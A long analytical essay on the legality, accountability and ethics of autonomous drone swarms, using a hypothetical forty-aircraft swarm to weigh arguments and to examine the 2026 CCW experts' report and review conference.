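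A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission found that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission is not a court, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The United States is not a member of the ICC, and recklessness might not meet the requirement of intent and knowledge in Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

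The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Bills in Congress would force the report's release. On 22 November the Russian site 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes had still not been stated. The families in Minab therefore have no official explanation, even though people approved the target and the planning records exist.

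### Which remedies would help

Event logs are the cheapest improvement. They should record the image, match score and time that each aircraft could send to its neighbours before attacking, along with the origin of every supporting report, the software version and the permissions in force. At 200 kilobytes a strike, the records of 39 strikes take up about eight megabytes, so every aircraft could carry a full set. If the aircraft destroy themselves when they attack, 39 strikes by a swarm of 40 leave only one to bring the records home, so a careful buyer would keep two or three unarmed. Digital signatures would reveal later changes to the records. As Minab shows, records held by the armed force help outsiders only if a court, legislature or independent investigator can demand them.

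A named commander should sign for the configuration, the area and the expected number of wrong strikes before launch, so that he cannot later claim nobody told him the error rate. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further, proposing "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. It would be unjust to imprison someone for a fault that was not his, but he could agree in advance to explain the strike publicly and give up his post. McKenzie's statement after Kabul suggests that accepting responsibility means little unless the consequences are fixed beforehand. The commander must also have the authority to refuse the mission.

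Strict state liability would help the families most directly. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause what looks like a war crime without anyone intending it or being reckless. She proposed holding states liable for such serious violations through a law of "war torts", modelled on the civil law of injuries. Under a strict version, the families would have to prove that the aircraft hit a protected bus, but not that anyone had been careless.

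A 1972 space law convention provides a precedent by making a state that launches a satellite absolutely liable for damage on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite crashed there in 1978. States may be less willing to accept such a rule for weapons, since they would have to pay for mistakes that are now lawful. If the rule covered only autonomous weapons, it might also encourage states to use human crews who make more errors.

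Liability would give buyers a reason to care about accuracy. If each wrongly attacked vehicle held two people and the state paid $100,000 in compensation for each death, the original mission would cost it about $4 million. The mission in the smaller box with all 20 launchers, where the aircraft hit two wrong vehicles, would cost it $400,000. A rich state could still treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, so they should not replace prosecuting someone who was reckless.

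Voluntary compensation needs no treaty or finding of fault. The US Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments to civilians harmed by American forces, but officials may choose not to pay, and relatives have no right to the money. A state that deploys the forty aircraft could commit in advance to fixed payments, a deadline and an independent body to hear claims. The families should not have to identify which aircraft hit the bus, since they could never obtain that evidence.

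## Weighing the military and ethical arguments

A government might accept weaker accountability if autonomous swarms won battles or saved many lives, but it should reject the swarms if they made wars bloodier or easier to start. Both sides have good arguments, but some of them concern remote control, ship defence or attacks on people, and apply only partly to a group like the forty aircraft.

### Fighting on when the link is jammed

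If a person has to approve every strike, an enemy with a good jammer can keep all forty aircraft from attacking, and the launchers go on firing. Suppose each of the 19 launchers the aircraft would have destroyed fires one missile at a town and kills five people, for a total of 95 deaths. If each of the 20 wrongly attacked vehicles held two people, attacking without approval would kill 40. On these invented figures, requiring approval leads to more deaths than it prevents.

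An indiscriminate attack is unlawful however many people it might save elsewhere, so a commander can't simply subtract the lives lost from the lives saved. That calculation also assumes that the only alternative to autonomy is to do nothing. A pilot can instead control a drone through a fibre-optic cable that it unreels as it flies, which leaves no radio signal to jam. In 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* quoted Vitaliy Goncharuk, the head of an AI company, as saying that fibre-optic cable had turned out far more effective than AI targeting. In the same article, a Ukrainian drone commander complained that trees confused the targeting software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles.

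Ukraine has used much more AI guidance since then, so these complaints may be partly out of date. Cables would also be impractical for forty aircraft that constantly cross each other's paths. But according to Euromaidan Press, automatic targeting works best 40 to 120 kilometres away against fixed, valuable targets such as radars and jamming stations. A mobile launcher among 2,000 other vehicles is much harder to target.

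A trial could settle much of this. Testers would jam the link and compare the autonomous group with a group that uses a relay aircraft and another that waits for the link to return. They would count how many launchers each group destroyed before the launchers fired, and how many wrong vehicles it hit.

### Speed against missiles and other swarms

In January 2024, the American destroyer USS *Gravely* used its automatic Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that mile in just over five seconds, too little time for anyone to study a picture and approve a shot. A swarm raises a similar problem. If forty drones appear five kilometres away and fly at 50 metres per second, they arrive in 100 seconds, which leaves the defenders two and a half seconds for each drone.

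This is a strong argument for automatic defence against incoming weapons, but a weaker one for attacking a missile launcher on a road. If the launcher's crew needs ten minutes to prepare a missile, there is time for a 30-second human check, provided there is a communications link and enough operators. A reviewer can therefore test the argument for each type of target by measuring the time between detection and the last useful moment to shoot.

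Speed also makes human supervision less reassuring. In the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* for the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns (2013) warned that a supervisor may be unable to override a machine that decides in nanoseconds using information the supervisor can't see. Such a weapon is in effect outside human control, even if the supervisor has a stop button. A government that says its swarm has to act faster than people can think therefore can't also claim that a person will catch its mistakes.

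### The advantage of numbers

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why a larger force gains more than its numbers suggest. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the derivation. Suppose R red aircraft fight G green ones. Each red aircraft destroys r green ones per minute, and each green aircraft destroys g red ones:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

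Dividing one equation by the other gives rR dR = gG dG, and integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

Red wins if the constant is positive, because it can never run out of aircraft first, and green wins if the constant is negative. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also reduces its own losses by destroying its attackers sooner.

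Suppose forty cheap aircraft, each with an effectiveness of 1, fight twenty better ones, each with an effectiveness of 3. The strengths are 1 × 40² = 1,600 and 3 × 20² = 1,200. The cheap aircraft win, and √(1,600 − 1,200) = 20 of them survive. An air force would need aircraft four times as effective to match a force twice its size.

The result reverses if the enemy can split the forty aircraft and fight each half in turn. The twenty better aircraft destroy the first twenty cheap ones with about 16 left, then destroy the rest with between 11 and 12 left. So if jamming splits a swarm, it can lose the advantage that justified its size.

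McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, summarises an article in the Chinese military's newspaper in which officers cite Lanchester's law to argue for large swarms of cheap machines. The officers still consider human judgement critical for planning and for responding to sudden developments. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, also uses Lanchester's work, together with equations for missile salvos. In a salvo, numbers matter most once they exceed what the defence can stop. If a base can shoot down 30 drones, 10 get through when 40 arrive and 20 get through when 50 arrive, so a quarter more drones doubles the hits.

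The square law fits real battles badly. It assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at an enemy throughout the fight. MacKay reports an analysis of many battles, in which the best-fitting exponent for the size of a force was about 0.7 instead of 2. With that exponent, the twenty better aircraft would easily beat the forty cheap ones. MacKay concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

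### Diminishing returns in simulated swarms

The simulations by Clark and colleagues allow for movement, limited weapon range and chance, which Lanchester's simple law leaves out. In a simulated battle between two swarms, doubling the number of attackers doubled the number of defenders needed to stop them, while doubling each attacker's rate of fire raised the number needed by only about half. Numbers therefore mattered more than rate of fire, roughly as the law predicts. But once there were enough defenders to destroy every attacker, adding more made no difference. If the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm became as hard to stop as one 10 to 100 times larger, and no realistic number of extra defenders would make up for that.

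For search, Clark and colleagues modelled underwater vehicles that divide an area between them and are lost at random. If the vehicles can share data, the results depend on

N_eff = V R (N − 1) / (λA)

where V is speed, R is sensor range, N is the number of vehicles, λ is the rate at which each is lost and A is the area. Coverage rises steeply until N_eff reaches about 1 and then levels off near 100 per cent. Without communication, full coverage needs a value above 10 (with N in place of N − 1).

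If the same formula held for aircraft flying at 20 metres per second with a sensor range of 200 metres, and each survived for two hours on average, about 15 could search the 400-square-kilometre box. The other 25 would add little coverage but would bring more warheads. If the aircraft did not communicate, the search would take about 139 of them.

Adding pursuers also brings diminishing returns when the targets scatter. According to the fitted formula, doubling the number of pursuers cuts the time needed to catch every target by about 65 per cent when there are too few pursuers, but by only about 23 per cent once there are enough. In one case, five pursuers with better route planning did as well as ten using the standard method. Clark and colleagues do not claim to have found universal laws, and their pursuers had perfect communication, so the points at which returns fall off could be different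 for real aircraft.

None of this requires the machines to choose their own targets. Human pilots struggle to fly more than about five drones each, according to Euromaidan Press, so large swarms need automatic flight and coordination. Human approval of targets becomes a bottleneck only when the swarm proposes targets faster than operators can check them. A useful experiment would give two equal swarms the same mission, with operators approving targets for only one of them.

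### Fewer deaths among one's own forces

Any government owes its soldiers protection from needless risk, and a commander who can send forty machines does not have to send forty pilots. Sparing those pilots may also decide whether a small country can keep fighting a larger one.

Most of the protection that autonomous swarms give crews comes from taking the pilot out of the aircraft. A remotely piloted drone protects its pilot too, so letting the software choose targets saves extra lives only if the link fails and the alternative is a crewed mission. A fair comparison would estimate how many crew members would die on such missions, and how many civilians the swarm would kill that the crews would have spared. Critics add that leaders may go to war more readily if few of their own people will die, an objection that also applies to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

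### Whether machines could spare civilians

The most ambitious argument for letting machines decide to kill is humanitarian. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, predicts that robots will eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure. It feels no anger or fear, can carry better sensors than human eyes, and can combine more information faster. It could also report abuses by the soldiers around it.

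Arkin's evidence about human soldiers comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a colleague who had injured or killed an innocent person. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

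Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) replies that soldiers sometimes have to understand a person's intentions, for instance to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not do this. This is a serious objection to a machine that attacks people at a checkpoint. It matters less when the target is a missile launcher, because recognizing one doesn't require understanding anyone's intentions, although its crew can still try to surrender.

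Arkin's argument has a different weakness when applied to the forty aircraft. The survey measured cruelty and attitudes, but the aircraft would kill civilians mostly by misidentifying vehicles, and removing anger does not help them tell a pipe lorry from a launcher. Arkin also hopes that robots can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which stressed people fit new information to what they already expect. A swarm can fail in a similar way without stress, because it becomes overconfident when it counts one report twice.

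Emotion can restrain people as well as corrupt them. Some soldiers refuse to shoot civilians even under orders, while a swarm would attack anything that matched the target profile its commander loaded. Arkin proposes software that would block unlawful attacks, but he calls his work very preliminary and includes distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

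Researchers could test his claim by showing trained crews and the software the same scenes, with the same sensors and time limits, and counting how often each would attack something protected. If crews made this error in 2 per cent of scenes and the software in 1 per cent, each would need to judge about 2,300 scenes to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The scenes would also have to include decoys and unfamiliar places.

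### Human dignity

Some opponents would object even if the software passed that test. Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged whether that force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Heyns similarly warned that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. On this view, killing is so serious that someone must at least consider whether this particular person should die. A machine that matches a person to a profile treats the victim as an object to be sorted, even if it makes no mistake.

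Dignity is a disputed ground for a ban, and Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names Birnbacher and Pop among the critics of relying on it. One difficulty is that soldiers have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and death from his shell is hardly more dignified than death from an autonomous weapon. Civilians who survived because a machine was more accurate might also doubt that their dignity required a less accurate weapon.

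Asaro could answer that the gunner's officer still judges one attack on one trench, while the commander of the forty aircraft judges a whole category. But tight limits on the mission reduce this difference.

The dignity argument doesn't depend on how often autonomous weapons make mistakes. Readers can test whether they accept it by supposing that an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as a human crew. Those who would still reject the weapon accept the dignity argument, while those whose objection would disappear were worried about accuracy or control.

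### Unpredictability

The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls for a complete ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It claims that adding AI increases unpredictability "exponentially", but gives no measurement to support that word. Still, the break points in simulated swarms do suggest a specific danger, which is that a commander's forecast may be good for forty aircraft but useless for thirty.

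The reply is that a commander needs to predict only what matters to the decision, such as the area, the number of strikes and the share that will go wrong. Designers can test whether these quantities are predictable by writing down a range for each before a trial. If the results keep falling outside those ranges, including after losses and jamming, the system is too unpredictable to use. But such trials can't show which vehicles will be hit.

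### Escalation between swarms

Suppose two hostile countries keep swarms on patrol along a border, with forty aircraft in total, and each swarm returns fire automatically. One aircraft mistakes a sensor fault for an attack and shoots. If each exchange of fire takes two seconds and doubles the number of aircraft involved, all forty are fighting after twelve seconds. The officers on both sides learn of the battle after it has begun, and they may not believe it was an accident.

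Stock markets had a similar problem in May 2010, when automated trading helped to push American share prices down sharply within minutes. An exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Two opposing armies have no similar authority that can stop both sides at once.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Players represented countries in a future conflict in Asia in which autonomous weapons were common. They changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. A single game with invented weapons can show how such a crisis could develop,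 but not how likely it is.

There is also evidence that uncrewed aircraft can calm a crisis. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. However, he had time to reconsider, which an automatic response would not have allowed.

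Repeated wargames would give better evidence, especially if half the teams had to approve every shot and the other half did not have to. Engineers could also simulate two countries' real response rules against each other, but the countries would have to share their software. Each country could more easily program its own swarm to withdraw when fired on near a border, but it would lose some aircraft as a result.

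### Spread to armed groups

The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to spread to armed groups and criminal organisations, although it cites no cases. These groups could afford the parts, since a simple AI targeting system costs about $150 per drone, according to an official at Ukraine's defence technology agency who spoke to Euromaidan Press. Armed groups have also used many drones at once. In January 2018, thirteen improvised drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, apparently on pre-programmed routes.

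Making the software work is harder than buying it. Ukrainian units began using AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June because a company sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and the kits performed badly. Soldiers fighting a drone war could not get good results from them, so a small armed group would probably struggle too, although poor accuracy matters less to a group that wants to kill civilians.

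A state's restraint would not stop others from developing the technology, but it could slow the spread, because an armed group can copy finished software from a captured drone far more easily than it can write its own. The best evidence of spread would be working recognition code in drones recovered from armed groups. Messages between the drones would show that they had coordinated. Encryption and export controls would help most if such groups were using copied military software.

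### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that large, armed and fully autonomous swarms belong in that category because they could cause mass harm and nobody would control them closely enough to keep civilians safe. Unlike a single autonomous gun, a swarm can become more destructive by adding members, without needing more operators.

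If a thousand small drones each killed one person, the death toll would be comparable to that of a severe chemical attack and far below that of an atomic bomb. The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of comparable destructive effect. A swarm of that size might meet the definition, but artillery can also kill thousands, and governments do not classify it as a weapon of mass destruction. Many of the drones would also miss, crash or be stopped by defences. The forty aircraft, which were sent to attack launchers, do not come close to meeting the definition. Even if every one hit a bus carrying 20 people, 800 people would die.

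Kallenborn's argument is more persuasive as a warning about what the same hardware could do with a different target profile. Someone who changed the target from "launcher" to "person" and used many more machines would have a weapon for massacres that needed few accomplices. The argument would be much stronger if a thousand drones could coordinate over a city despite jamming, but the largest decentralised flight described earlier had 100 unarmed aircraft.

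### Mines, torpedoes and ship guns as precedents

Weapons have attacked without individual approval for more than a century, as supporters often point out, but governments and crews have also limited them. A 1907 Hague convention required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lost control of them, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. Most states later banned anti-personnel landmines, largely because the mines could not distinguish a soldier from a child. Mines are therefore a better precedent for regulating swarms than for allowing them to decide to kill.

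A homing torpedo is closer to the forty aircraft because it moves and finds its own way to a ship. In the Second World War, German submarine crews had to dive deep after firing an early acoustic model, in case it turned towards the noise of their own boat. But a crew usually fires a torpedo at a vessel or convoy it has already detected, and the weapon runs for only minutes, so it resembles a drone finishing an attack on a target its operator chose.

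Ship defence guns select targets automatically, and they have made mistakes. In 1991, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at decoy material released by the battleship USS *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft instead of the target it was towing, though both airmen survived. Navies still accept these guns because they protect one ship for short periods, fire mostly at fast objects coming towards it, and have a crew beside them who can switch them off. This makes them a sound precedent for defending against drones and missiles, but not for searching 400 square kilometres of roads for targets.

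The closest older weapons to these swarms are the American Captor mine and Israel's Harpy drone. The Captor waited on the seabed, listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo at them. The Harpy circles over an area and dives onto radars it detects. Both select targets that nobody has individually identified, but they rely on signals that few civilian objects produce. Appearance is a less reliable guide, because a lorry can look like a launcher. These weapons also don't share target reports, so one weapon's mistake cannot cause another to attack.

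### Swarms or single weapons, machines or people

Many objections to swarms apply equally to a single autonomous weapon, and some become much weaker if the targets have nobody inside.

| Objection | Against a single autonomous weapon | Added by decentralised control | If the targets are uncrewed machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Applies fully | Almost nothing | Mostly disappears |
| Unpredictability | Applies | Abrupt changes after losses or broken links | Remains, since a mistake can still kill people |
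| Escalation | Applies | False alarms can spread through the group | Remains, though the first losses may kill nobody |
| Spread to armed groups | Applies | Little, since uncoordinated drones may be enough | Remains, since users can change the target profile |
| Mass killing | Applies weakly | Many attacks without many operators | Mostly disappears unless someone changes the profile |

A government that accepts the dignity argument should therefore reject even a lone sentry gun that shoots people. One that worries mainly about emergent behaviour could allow the gun but forbid swarms. The easiest swarm to justify is a group of interceptors that attacks only incoming drones over open sea, where the main remaining risks are escalation and mistakenly hitting a crewed aircraft.

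The forty aircraft fall between these cases. Their target profile describes a machine, but a strike on a launcher will probably kill its crew. The crew are combatants, and a pilot could lawfully attack them too. Still, calling this an attack on machines would hide the fact that software selected a vehicle with people in it. A reviewer should therefore ask who is likely to be inside or beside the target, as well as what the profile describes.

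## What states have agreed and what they still dispute

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Someone judging the forty aircraft has to use the general law of war, treaties on other kinds of weapon, and several non-binding texts that states have agreed to.

States have held most of their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its protocols cover several kinds of weapon, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), and each binds only the states that accept it. The mines protocol applies to munitions placed on, under or near the ground, so it doesn't cover an aircraft circling above a road. A set of guiding principles from 2019, several General Assembly resolutions and a report that government experts adopted in September 2026 have no legal force, so a state doesn't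 break the law just by ignoring them. A reviewer can still cite them as evidence of what governments accept.

### Talks since 2014

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Two years later they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that IHL applies fully to these weapons. Moyes (2019), writing for Article 36, objected that this principle steers the discussion away from human rights law and adds nothing, because everyone already assumes that the law of war applies in war. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to block treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference, and members settled for ten more days of talks. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General,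 António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) links their appeal to impatience with the slow talks. Later in 2023, CCW members asked the experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

### The experts' report of September 2026

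The experts met for 30 days over three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Their last session was due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. That afternoon, with the text unfinished, he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of keeping the official date unchanged while talks run late. The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but the official date of adoption is 4 September.

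All the delegations accepted the report, partly because it does not commit them to anything. France's delegate reminded the others that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations.

To reach agreement, states accepted a weaker text than the draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened provisions that had wide support. The United Nations has published transcripts of the last sessions, in which the chair and several delegations explain how they understood the changes. Speech-recognition software produced these transcripts, so a lawyer should check any phrase in them against the adopted report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

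### Whether forty aircraft are one weapon

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of technological components with "one or more weapons". With no operator intervening in these tasks, the combination can identify a target, select it and engage it.

Because the December wording includes "one or more", the swarm's forty aircraft can count as one system. Suppose aircraft 7 identifies a launcher, the shared target list selects it and aircraft 12 destroys it. If the description covered only single machines, a government could argue that neither aircraft is an autonomous weapon, because neither performs all three steps.

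Delegates kept adjusting this sentence. Sari (2026) quotes a version in which only the components have to be functionally integrated. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel found "functionally integrated" ambiguous and possibly too broad, and said that "operate together" answered several of its concerns. Aircraft that exchange target reports and bid for tasks would meet either test. The ten drones reportedly sent out near Bakhmut might meet neither as a group, but each drone would be an autonomous weapon by itself if it did all three things.

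Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record how the group understood the final description in paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the description depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group did not adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A swarm with an autonomous mode therefore seems to meet the description even if its operators normally approve every strike.

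He also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only the category and the system chooses the objects within it, the system still counts as autonomous. The commander of the forty aircraft might argue that his system is not autonomous because he is attacking a specific group, one missile brigade. A reviewer can test that claim by asking what would happen if a launcher from a different brigade drove into the box. The aircraft would attack it too, because it matches the profile, so the commander has chosen a category.

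*Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, makes much of this argument about verbs look unhelpful. It points out that people always do part of the identifying before launch, when they choose the criteria, build the profile and set how confident a match must be. It recommends asking which of these tasks people perform. For the forty aircraft, that means examining the match threshold and who set it.

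### Effects that nobody can anticipate

The December draft prohibits the use of these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". In August 2026, when this prohibition was paragraph 32 of the draft, the ICRC called it essential. It gave equal importance to a companion clause requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The prohibition appears to have stayed in the text, since Türkiye still counted paragraph 32 among the clauses worded as "must" a few hours before the adoption. Some delegations had complained that the terms of the companion clause had no agreed meaning in IHL. The chair tried to keep those terms by adding explanations, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final text contains none of the four requirements.

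States have therefore agreed on a prohibition but not on how to show that a weapon complies with it. The commander of the forty aircraft can anticipate about 20 false nominations but not which vehicles they will be, and two governments could disagree about whether he has anticipated the effects. The words "as required by IHL" would not settle the matter, because existing law is what they disagree about. The clause is more useful against a swarm whose behavior after heavy losses nobody has tested. If its designers have no forecast for a group of twenty, they cannot claim to have anticipated what that group will do.

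### Limits on area, duration and number of attacks

Under the December draft, states "should" make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. One way is to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Another clause calls for a defined perimeter.

The clause pushes a commander to set four limits, but the draft contains no figures, so the limits need not be tight. An order that allows forty attacks on one type of launcher, within 400 square kilometres and two hours, sets all four, yet by the earlier estimate about half the strikes would still hit the wrong vehicle.

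Two other clauses in the draft matter more for a swarm under jamming. States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disarm itself. Because of the "or", aircraft that nobody can recall would still comply if each one disarmed its own warhead. States should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. A new auction among the aircraft changes which of them attacks each target but not the mission, whereas a group that widened its own search area after finding nothing would break this rule. A quorum defined as a majority of the aircraft in contact is harder to classify, because it shrinks without human intervention as links fail, although a person wrote the quorum rule beforehand.

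The four limits probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions, and the chair later told members that the report specifies how people exercise control. A lawyer who relies on one of the limits should quote the adopted report rather than the December draft, because a change from "should" to "may", for instance, would considerably alter what the limit requires.

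### Human judgement and control

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the transcripts, both Türkiye and the chair used the phrase "control and human judgment" by the end. If the adopted text has the words in that order, "human" may describe only the judgement. A government could then argue that a timer and a boundary provide the control, and that the commander finished exercising his judgement when he launched the aircraft. Human Rights Watch reads the report more strongly, as affirming that compliance with the law requires both human control and human judgement.

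Türkiye also recorded its view that the phrase sets no standard beyond existing IHL and doesn't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Few governments ask for that much control. But the statement shows that the agreed wording settles little, since states that want a person to approve each attack and states that want only limits before launch can both accept it.

The final text of the same paragraphs omits the December draft's mention of ethical considerations. The draft also required compliance with international law in general, while the final text, according to Human Rights Watch, covers only IHL. This second change makes no difference to the forty aircraft in a war, but it would matter if a government used them against smugglers on its border in peacetime, because human rights law would then apply instead.

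### The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer

In December the draft still had a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It allowed states to keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures.

In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations refused the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing "shall" with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. In den Bosch suggested that future negotiators could return to the subject. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to cover the risk that buyers pass such weapons on.

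The final text also omits earlier references to design and development, so it deals mainly with use. But engineers make most of the important choices about a swarm before it is used, perhaps in a country that never goes to war. Apart from any weapons review, little in the September report would stop a company from selling the forty aircraft to an army that cannot test them.

### What the November conference decided

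The experts recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse their text and decide what the group should do next. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to begin negotiating a rulebook. Members instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

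Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but admitted that Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of the year. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. The experts had been drafting elements of an instrument and must now produce the instrument itself, but a voluntary code of conduct would fulfil the mandate. Members must also agree on it by consensus, so a single government could leave them without an instrument in 2028.

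Support for new rules is broader than the outcome suggests. In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new law. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and by early September there were 70, a majority of the 128 parties. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules in November.

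Support in the UN General Assembly is wider still. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The full Assembly votes separately on the committee's drafts, usually in December, so the October count is only the committee's. Neither vote is binding, and a government can vote for negotiations and later reject the resulting treaty.

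### Why governments disagree

Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough, as The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reported in March. Russia's delegate set out the argument in full in September, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing case for restricting these weapons in advance and expected them to reduce some of the harm of war. He also called the CCW the best place for the talks and said other forums were counterproductive. A government that opposes new rules has good reason to prefer the CCW, where it can veto them.

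The United States also opposes a binding treaty, but in 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct. In November 2026 it told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control that week. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays a Guardian report in which diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but described the American delegates as looking for a compromise.

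China's position is less clear. Its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW, and Antena 3 lists China among the countries open to a new protocol. But Human Rights Watch's 2021 list recorded it as wanting new law "on use only", which would still allow development. China could also support a ban with the narrow terms it proposed in 2022 and keep building swarms like the forty aircraft.

Reports conflict on the position of the larger European countries. Antena 3 describes European and NATO states as open to a protocol, but also names Britain, France and Germany among those arguing for a non-binding agreement. Both could be true if these governments see a voluntary text as a first step. In September, Britain's delegate asked for "meaningful progress" within the CCW without saying whether the result should be binding.

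Austria speaks for many of the states that want a treaty. Its delegate warned that a "myriad" of national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the questions the experts had left open. Campaigners mostly argue that a treaty is urgent. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for one within a year, before armed forces come to depend on these weapons.

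The case for common rules is strong where governments read the law differently, as they do on whether a forecast of 20 wrong strikes counts as anticipating the effects. But a treaty would help only if it settled such questions. In the September report, negotiators reached agreement by choosing words that each side reads in its own way, and they could write the same words into a treaty.

### A ban on weapons that target people

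The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. In August it proposed wording that would cover a weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or whose target profile represents a person. The draft contained no such ban, and the ICRC was still asking for one after the November conference.

The ICRC's main reason is that it finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread beyond armies, including to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort. Opponents can reply that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and that a sentry gun inside a fenced and mined strip may endanger no one else. The ICRC's concern about spread would still apply, because the gun's owner could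 move it to a street.

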